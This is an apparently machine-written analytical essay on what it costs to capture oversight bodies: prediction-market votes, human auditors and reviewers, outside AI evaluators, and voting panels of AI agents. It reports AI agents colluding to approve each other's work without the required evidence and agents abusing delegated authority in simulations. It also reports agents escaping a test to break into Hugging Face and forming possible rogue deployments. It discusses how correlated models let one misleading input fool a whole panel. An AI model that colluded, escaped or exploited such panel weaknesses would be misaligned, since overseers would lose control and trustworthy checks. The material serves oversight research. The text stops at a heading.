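Liu and colleagues suggest using *open interest*, the total value of bets still open, to estimate how much someone could gain by controlling a ruling. If open interest is $5 million and half the votes are enough to win, the rule requires $10 million of stake. If somebody has a private contract with a bank that pays $15 million on the same ruling, the possible gain rises to $20 million and the ruling needs $40 million of stake, but the rule would still require only $10 million. Their model allows for outsiders who pay voters, but its guarantee holds only if the estimate of the gain includes those outsiders' bets.

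Deb and colleagues' definition of profit from corruption includes such contracts, but they are hard to find. Adding up everyone's bets can hide the problem because, as Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, gains and losses can cancel out across all traders while individual traders still stand to gain a great deal. Borrowing makes this worse because it lets a trader with little money hold a large position. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) adds that making a market's price harder to manipulate does not reduce the incentive to bribe someone involved in the event itself.

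An outsider can also bet against a company. A *short seller* borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose a panel's refusal to approve a new AI model would reduce the developer's market value by 2%, from $500 billion to $490 billion. A short seller with a $50 million position would gain $1 million. That is a tiny part of the $10 billion shareholders would lose, but it may be enough to bribe a reviewer. The panel therefore has to withstand people who want a safe model blocked, not only those who want a dangerous one approved.

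### When one capture decides many cases

An attacker who keeps control of a mechanism can profit from every ruling it makes. Market Briefs puts the past year's UMA disputes at nearly 2,000 contracts with roughly $5 billion at stake, or about $2.5 million each. If an attacker could extract 1% of the value in dispute, the average ruling would yield $25,000. Buying half of a $25 million stake would make little sense for one such ruling, but the same purchase could bring in $50 million over 2,000 rulings.

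Corrupt rulings eventually attract attention, and the attacker may then lose control. If the gain from each ruling is *g* and the chance of losing control after each one is *d*, then

expected total gain = *g* / *d*

If an attacker gains $25,000 from each decision and has a 5% chance of losing control each time, the expected total gain is $500,000. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected total is $25 million. So the value of a capture may depend more on how long it stays hidden than on the size of any one decision.

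Attackers can stay hidden longer by choosing ambiguous cases. CryptoRank observes that most attacks on UMA's votes involve questions ambiguous enough for plausible deniability. One dispute, in June 2026, was over whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent" peace by the 15th. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine token holders had half the voting power. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reported that over 99% of the votes cast by then were for "yes", which went on to win. CTech quotes a bettor who objected that nobody had published a signed agreement by the deadline. Nothing suggests that anyone bought this vote, but outsiders would have found it hard to tell if someone had.

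The value controlled by UMA votes includes undisputed Polymarket bets, because an attacker with enough votes could dispute a correct answer and then overturn it. The low dispute rate that Polymarket's defenders cite therefore doesn't limit the value controlled. A spokeswoman quoted in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* said that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, about 1%, though a first dispute often leads to a new proposal instead of a vote.

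### What a model's release is worth

The methods below come from ordinary business and risk analysis, and they give rough figures at best.

A release decision determines whether a company may start selling a model. To the company, approval is worth the difference between its income if the panel approves and its income if the panel refuses. A refusal often only delays sales while the company fixes something, so the cost of delay is a good place to start.

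Sales from an earlier launch provide a low estimate. When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it said that its programming tool Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, about three months after its full launch. That is about $42 million a month. If the launch had come a month later and sales had followed the same path before levelling off at that rate, the company would have lost one month's sales, or about $42 million.

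According to the same announcement, Anthropic's total sales were running at about $1 billion a year in January 2025 and over $5 billion a year in August, so the annual rate rose by about $500 million a month. As a high estimate, a month's delay would cost the company about $500 million in sales if all that growth depended on new models and the delay kept it a month behind for a year.

A month's delay would thus have cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The lost profit would be smaller, since running the models is expensive, but the total could be higher if customers left permanently for a competitor. The figures are from 2025, and a delay would probably cost more at today's level of sales.

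Even a rough range can settle the question. The low estimate is more than 200 times the $180,000 it cost to capture the invented grant panel at the start, so a release panel that cost the same to capture would fail the test, whatever the exact figure. Passing is harder because the cost of capture must exceed a high estimate of what any attacker could gain, including rivals and short sellers.

### Rewards and permissions

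During training, a person or program often scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. These scores are the *training reward*. A single score has almost no effect, but someone who controls the scoring can change how the model behaves for all its users.

One way to value control over a model's training is to estimate how much business it could redirect. Suppose people use a model to choose $1 billion of purchases a year, and a corrupt scorer trains it to steer 1% of them to one supplier. If the supplier makes a 20% profit on sales, it gains $2 million a year. Another way is to estimate the cost of repair, including finding the fault, retraining the model and replacing it everywhere. This underestimates the harm because it leaves out what the model did before anyone noticed.

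A *permission to act* lets an AI agent do something specific, such as pay a bill or delete a file. For payments, the spending limit is the most that one approval can control. If an agent may pay up to $5,000 at a time and asks for approval 200 times a day, someone who captures the approver and goes unnoticed for ten days controls up to $10 million. For file deletions, the cost of restoring the files is a reasonable estimate of the value controlled if backups exist.

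Some permissions lead to others. An agent that gets permission to read a folder may find a password in it, and the permission then controls everything the password opens. A reviewer who looks only at the requested action will underestimate the value the decision controls, so the estimate should cover everything the agent could reach afterward. Limits on what the agent can reach make the estimate smaller and more reliable.

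### Where money figures fail

For accidents and misuse, the usual method is to multiply the harm by its probability. This works well when there are records of similar events, as there are for payment fraud, but poorly for new dangers. Suppose a model might help someone cause $10 billion of damage, and experts put the added chance anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. The expected harm is then between $10,000 and $10 million, and choosing a figure in the middle would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

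No one can defend a money figure for the worst outcomes, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Governments do put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they plan roads, but they base it on what people will pay for slightly more safety, so it is of little use for valuing the end of a society. An overseer can still estimate in money what a commercial attacker would gain from a release, but should describe the catastrophic harm separately and leave it out of the ratio.

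The value an attacker could extract from a decision may have no price. A government might want a rival's model blocked for military reasons, and would pay far more than any company could earn from the decision. When the attacker is an AI system trying to deceive its scorer, the more useful questions are whether it can succeed and how often it can try.

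## Human reviewer panels and outside evaluators

A company can often get a favourable review without bribing anyone. It may be able to choose the reviewer, pay the reviewer's fee, decide what the reviewer sees, offer a job afterward or threaten dismissal, and most of these cost it almost nothing. In the strongest field experiment on the subject, auditors whom factories had chosen and paid reported that 7% of the factories broke a pollution limit, when 59% actually did. AI companies still choose their outside evaluators and control much of what those evaluators see, but nobody has shown that the evaluators reached false conclusions.

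### Capturing a reviewer without a bribe

| Method | Why it works | Cost to the company under review |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reviewer | Some reviewers already lean toward approval | Almost nothing |
| Paying the reviewer | A harsh reviewer may not get the next contract | Nothing beyond the normal fee |
| Controlling access | The reviewer never sees the worst evidence | Almost nothing |
| Offering a later job | A harsh reviewer may not get the job | A salary, but the company gets an employee for it |
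| Threatening dismissal | A harsh reviewer loses the position | Nothing, if the threat works |

Suppose 20 people are qualified to review an AI model, and four of them sincerely believe that almost any model is safe. A company that can pick a panel of three will get its approval by picking from those four. If the panel were drawn at random, reviewers from that group would form a majority only about 9% of the time. By choosing the panel, the company has determined the decision, even though no reviewer lied or took money.

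Controlling access works even on reviewers whom no one could bribe, because they report honestly on what they have seen. The prospect of a job can influence many reviewers at once, since a company with one vacancy can interest a dozen of them and has to pay only the one it hires.

Companies also have innocent reasons for most of these powers. Somebody has to pay reviewers, and a company that shows its secrets to outsiders will want some control over what they publish. The powers make capture easy, but a company may never use them to change a result.

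### What it takes to keep a reviewer honest

Gary Becker and George Stigler, in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), asked how to pay inspectors and police officers so that they refuse bribes. Their answer was to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss anyone caught taking a bribe. In a simplified version that ignores interest and lets a dishonest reviewer keep the bribe,

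wage needed = pay elsewhere + bribe / (chance of being caught × years left in the job)

If a reviewer could earn $150,000 a year elsewhere and somebody offers a bribe of $100,000, the formula gives these wages:

| Chance of being caught | Years left in the job | Wage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | $200,000 |
| 2% | 10 | $650,000 |
| 20% | 1 | $650,000 |

Reviewers close to retirement are expensive to keep honest because they have little future pay to lose. Becker and Stigler therefore add a pension that a dishonest employee forfeits. To avoid overpaying everyone, they would also charge each recruit an entrance fee, pay interest on it during their career, and return it as the pension. With a 20% chance of being caught, a $500,000 fee would offset a $100,000 bribe in any year.

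The entrance fee works like stake in that a reviewer forfeits it for misconduct, and as with slashing, someone has to prove the misconduct. Few reviewers could afford a $500,000 fee, and an employer who keeps forfeited fees has a reason to accuse honest reviewers.

Wages also cannot be high enough to deter bribes over the largest decisions. A month's delay to a new AI model could cost its developer $42 million in sales, on the low estimate given earlier. If the developer offered one reviewer that much and the chance of being caught was 20%, the reviewer would need to stand to lose $210 million to be deterred by money alone. Prison, disgrace and conscience also deter people, so bribing a real reviewer would cost more than the formula gives. But members of a panel may accept less if they don't expect to cast the deciding vote.

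High pay discourages honesty if it comes from the company under review, because a reviewer who expects $500,000 in future pay could lose it by writing a critical report. Becker and Stigler's scheme, in which the pay premium rewards honesty, assumes that the employer wants honest work.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) relies more on rewards. In its model, an owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would let the owner pay the worker less, and the worker would pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the owner must pay the supervisor at least as much for handing over the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

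The builder in the earlier example would pay the inspector up to $400,000 to stay silent, so the city would have to offer the inspector about that much for proof of the missing steel. That would be affordable if the reward deterred most builders from breaking the rules, because the city would then seldom have to pay it.

Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If supervisors could forge evidence, a large reward would encourage them to invent faults. Some evidence about AI models is hard to forge because other people can rerun the test, as when a reviewer reports that a model deleted files it was told to keep. A reviewer's opinion that a model is probably deceptive is much easier to exaggerate.

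### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested several of these ideas together in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat, India, required certain industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could order a plant to close for serious violations, so a clean report was valuable.

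The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called *back-checking*.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

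Under the existing system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The changes made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

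Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant did not choose or pay them. The result therefore cannot be due to the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants in the old system had to buy an audit anyway, and the false report came with it. The researchers did not need to find bribes to show that the audits were corrupt. The prospect of being hired again may have been enough to make auditors file false reports, in which case the cost of capture was close to zero.

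Because the researchers made the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, for example. Back-checks work well on chimneys because two people with the same instrument should get similar readings. But two honest experts could easily disagree about whether an AI model is safe, which would make it harder to catch a dishonest expert.

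### Reviewers who trade favours

In computer science, researchers submit papers to conferences, and other researchers decide which to accept. A paper at a leading conference can help its author get a job or a promotion. Authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's names. Reviewers usually say which papers they would like to review, a step called *bidding*.

Michael Littman's *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021) describes how groups of researchers abuse peer review. Members tell one another the titles of their papers, hide their connections and bid to review each other's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then write glowing reviews whatever the quality of the papers. Some also pressure reviewers outside the ring.

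Members of a collusion ring need no money to trade favourable reviews, so the cost of capture is a few hours' work and the risk of exposure. Although the conference formally assigns reviewers, members in effect choose who reviews their own papers.

Colluding reviewers may face little risk of exposure. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, added simulated rings to realistic bidding data and tried to find them with existing fraud-detection programs. In one dataset, undetected members were assigned to review up to 30% of the papers by others in their ring. When ten members bid on all of each other's papers, no program identified a group that overlapped with the real ring by more than 31%. The tests used only bids, so a conference that also examined reviews or the members' past collaborations might do better.

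Nobody knows how common such rings are. They matter for AI oversight wherever the people under review also review others. If AI companies judged one another's models, two could agree to be lenient with each other, though competitors also have a reason to be harsh.

### AI companies and their evaluators in 2026

AI companies increasingly let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

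| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewers? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four groups and must approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | METR and Transluce take no payment. OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace for Transluce |
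| What can they see? | Much of what an employee can see | Material on agreed topics. OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Who can end access? | Probably Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary | The pilots end after six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |

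The companies choose their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did, but METR and Transluce do not depend on them for fees. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts none from employees of leading AI companies. However, it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, which would be costly to replace. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can screen staff on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could also use them to keep out a troublesome reviewer.

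Other evaluators have closer business ties. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to test its models. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet. A pooled fund would resemble the one in the Gujarat experiment, which suggests that such a fund should be combined with independent assignment of evaluators and checks on their work.

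*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a report that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. The prospect of such a sale could influence an evaluator far more than a fee. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it cares about more than money. OpenAI's protocol also covers conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between evaluator and developer.

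Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the redactions Anthropic can require more narrowly, as covering "certain sensitive findings." Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

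METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning. A company might make redactions like these either to protect trade secrets or to hide bad news.

The earlier terms gave Anthropic more power, letting it veto the whole of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto might still make reviewers more careful in what they write, but their account gives no sign that it did.

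OpenAI controls what assessors can learn from its staff. Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar Apollo from publishing anything based on employees' remarks unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships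 with them.

Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale researchers think this could prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would suit a company with something to hide, and the company would lose almost nothing by withholding access. Apollo has a partial defence because it has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has a similar right, and will also give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

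### Dependence and capture

Evaluators have given the clearest evidence that dependence affects their work. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under a rule that let any of the four withdraw without the public finding out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced this rule and made METR slower to object to redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

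This influence falls well short of capture. The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. A captured evaluator would probably have avoided saying so. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers have to trust its claim that the omissions did not matter.

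Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, takes a harsher view. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the law would not let an accountant with such ties audit a company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The article appeared a month before Anthropic published its new terms, but the point about revocation still seems right because Anthropic's promise of access is only voluntary.

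These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They show that the cost of capture might be low, not that capture has happened. In Gujarat, the auditors' dependence was visible from the start, but only a second set of measurements proved that their reports were false. No comparable check exists for AI evaluators, so outsiders cannot tell whether, or how much, dependence has distorted their findings.

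The value controlled is also uncertain. These evaluators cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so their reports are worth less to an attacker than a formal approval would be. The reports can still affect customers, investors and governments. If a government required a favourable report before release, the value controlled would rise to the value of the release decision, while the cost of limiting an evaluator's access would stay near zero.

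### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend partly on company staff who will talk to them, and the company can fire those staff. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

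Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The company had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

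The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule while trying to help an investigation. A company needs some rules on confidential information, but it could enforce them more strictly against people who embarrass it.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff, and the three researchers said they feared this had already happened. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in pay and shares if fired, and now sees a 5% chance that speaking frankly to an evaluator will lead to that. Speaking frankly would then cost the employee an expected $100,000, while the employee's silence costs the company nothing.

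### Hiring safety researchers for almost nothing

A satirical model applies Houy's argument about buying up a currency to the hiring of safety researchers. An AI company wants to hire enough of them to look responsible to governments and the public. The researchers think the company is dangerous and want it to spend more on safety in return for their joining.

Suppose the company needs ten researchers and would spend up to $50 million on safety to get them. If the ten bargained together, they could demand most of that. The company instead offers to spend an extra $1,000 on safety for each person who joins. Each researcher accepts because $1,000 more for safety is better than nothing, so the company gets its good reputation for $10,000. Like a voter whose vote isn't pivotal, each researcher ignores the effect of the whole group's decision.

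One reply is that the model includes only one company. If several companies wanted the same researchers, they would have to bid against one another, and a rival could offer $2,000, then $3,000, and so on. The price would rise toward the $5 million each researcher is worth to a company in this example, unless the companies agreed not to compete.

Competition would help safety only if the companies bid in safety spending. If they bid in salaries, the researchers would get richer without making the companies safer. The model is a joke, has no data, and assumes that researchers achieve nothing more after they join. Some probably change how their companies behave, but their presence alone is weak evidence of that.

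## Consensus among AI agents

A vote among nine AI agents can cost as little to capture as a single agent if they all run on the same model, because the same attacks tend to work on all of them. Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. In one test, nine models from seven families supplied only about as much independent information as two voters. In other experiments, agents broke rules together without being bribed.

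### How agents vote

Agents can vote on the answer to a question or on whether to approve something, such as a payment or a piece of code. The voters may be different models or copies of the same model. Copies sometimes disagree because language models generate text partly at random.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested having copies of a model vote on its answers. The model writes an answer, six copies vote on it, and the system discards the answer and tries again unless at least four approve. In one test, a user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem. The model gave a wrong answer 62% of the time without voting and 15.6% of the time with it. In another test, a chatbot had to keep a password secret, and voting reduced leaks from 22% to 3.2%.

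Watts and Sokol also prove that adding voters can make failures as rare as a designer likes, if voters approve some good answer more often than any bad one. An attacker would try to break that condition. In the maths test, each copy approved the average wrong answer about 21% of the time, so such an answer would get the four out of six votes needed to pass only about 2% of the time. A wrong answer that each copy approved 90% of the time would pass 98% of the time, and a larger panel with the same two-thirds rule would pass it even more often.

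Multiplying the cost of misleading one agent by the number needed for a majority overstates the cost of capture when the agents are copies of the same model. To win over five of nine people, an attacker has to find out what would tempt or fool each of them. Copies of a model share *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. If finding that input costs $20,000, the attacker probably pays $20,000 to mislead five copies, not $100,000. The input may also work on the next decision.

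### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes depends on the number of agents, *n*, and the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if one agent's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if all the agents make mistakes on exactly the same questions. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 votes. Even 900 such agents would count as slightly less than two, because the result cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

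The formula comes from the way averages vary. If each agent is right with probability *p*, then

variance of the share of correct votes = *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If agents are independent, the variance in the share of them that are right shrinks toward zero as the panel grows, so the majority of a large panel is almost certain to be right if each agent is right more often than not. If agents are correlated, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, where *p* is the probability that each agent is right and *ρ* is the correlation between agents. Adding more agents therefore soon has almost no effect.

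### Five agents on one model

The effective number describes accidental mistakes on ordinary questions, and it can still overstate the cost of capture. Suppose nine agents decide by simple majority whether a payment may go out. Five run on model A and always make the same mistakes. The other four run on models B, C, D and E, and the agents' errors are otherwise independent.

Ten of the 36 possible pairs of agents then have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.28, which gives 2.8 effective votes. But an attacker only has to influence model A, because its five votes are a majority.

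A better measure for capture is the smallest number of models that together hold enough votes to win. That number is one here, but it would be two if the operator moved one agent from A to a new model, F.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar problem when mistakes were concentrated in a small group of AI judges. The measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

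An attacker can influence a model by finding an input that misleads it, planting material in its training data, or bribing someone at the company that supplies it. Different models can also share a weak point outside their weights. If all nine agents read the same forged report or take instructions from the same operator, the attacker again has only one target.

### How often models make the same mistakes

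Models from different companies share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate.

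Different brands may even use the same underlying model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Someone who put both on a panel for variety might in effect have counted one model's vote twice.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models, adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Among models from different developers, mistakes became more alike as ability rose. The researchers also had nine models grade the answers of 39 models. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. A developer who can choose the judge could therefore get a better score at no cost by picking a judge similar to its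 own model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the most direct test of a panel of models. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

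Some of those sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the most common human answer was not always clearly right. But on another test, which had definite answers, the nine models still counted as only two votes. Using one model per family did not help, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

Later panels show the same pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations. Hossain and colleagues tested small open models, which anyone can download, and leading commercial ones.

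| Panel | Agents | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Shop-labelling judges (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

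A higher number of effective votes does not always mean better decisions. The majority verdict of the three leading models in the table was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. The number of effective votes also depends on how it is measured. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges counted as about two votes when each answer was either right or wrong. Measures based on the full spread of human opinion gave between 2.3 and 6.5 votes.

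An overseer who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims, then

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, and 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Reducing the correlation to 0.4 would lower the 5.5% to 4.6%. Halving each model's error rate instead would lower it to 2.6%.

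Gorbett and colleagues read 15 open models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Choosing accurate models may therefore matter more than choosing models from different families, at least when nobody is trying to fool them.

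### The case for mixed panels

The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, even though it counted as fewer than three votes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that varied agents consistently did better than a larger number of identical ones with the same computing budget.

Li and colleagues also tested choosing panel members for variety. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. This raised their measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy slightly, even though the new members were individually weaker.

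In other panels, voting did not outperform the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli's best single model also matched or beat the panel.

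These comparisons leave out capture. A designer needs questions with known answers to find the best model, and relying on that model alone gives an attacker a single target. A panel that is no more accurate can still be harder to capture if none of its models holds a majority.

Separate providers help even when their models make similar mistakes. One misleading input might fool several companies' models at once, but an attacker who bribes an employee at one company usually gains control of only that company's models. If no company supplies more than four of the nine agents, the attacker has to corrupt at least two companies.

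Giving the agents different information protects against forged evidence. Suppose three of nine agents read a developer's own test results, three run new tests, and three read reports from users. Forged test results would then directly mislead at most three agents. But each agent also knows less and may make more honest mistakes.

In the example with five agents on model A, a unanimity rule would force the attacker to influence all five models, though a rival could then block a payment by influencing only one.

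### Agents that break rules together

The cost of capture assumes that decision-makers follow the rules until an attacker influences them, but AI agents sometimes break the rules without such influence. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three invented systems of authority. Another model checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses. The table shows the share of runs with at least one case of severe corruption.

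| Model | "Communist" system | "Socialist" system | "US federal" system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80% | 50% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system mattered more than the model, except where a model failed every time. The "socialist" system, which relied on shared authority and collective oversight, did best with both GPT-5 mini and Claude. The labels refer to game rules, not real countries. Judging by the percentages, each combination appears to have been run only about ten times, and the worst system differed between the two models, so the evidence that the system matters more is weak. The experiment does show that agents with authority can abuse it without an attacker spending any resources to capture them.

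Agents that check each other's work can also start approving it without the required evidence. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) told pairs of agents that they could approve a partner's work only after receiving its complete log. The logs were too long to send, so the rule required the agents to reject everything. But they earned points when a verdict matched the true quality of the work, which usually meant approving it. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents approved anyway. An earlier study by Shi and colleagues used the same game and found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models.

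The collusion continued after the reward ended. When Cahyono told the agents that points had stopped, pairs still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. When one agent was replaced with a newcomer running on a different model while points continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. An attacker who had once established collusion like this might not need to keep rewarding the agents to maintain it.

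Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion, as did letting them send complete logs. With complete logs, agents that had colluded approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had been ignoring a rule they could not satisfy, which is less worrying than knowingly approving bad work.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents in cooperative teams a private channel. Most of the models they tested showed some tendency to collude without being told to. But agents often planned to collude and then acted normally, so judging by their messages alone can exaggerate the problem. In August 2026, METR reported coordination outside such experiments, among AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another.

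### What would count as a bribe to a model

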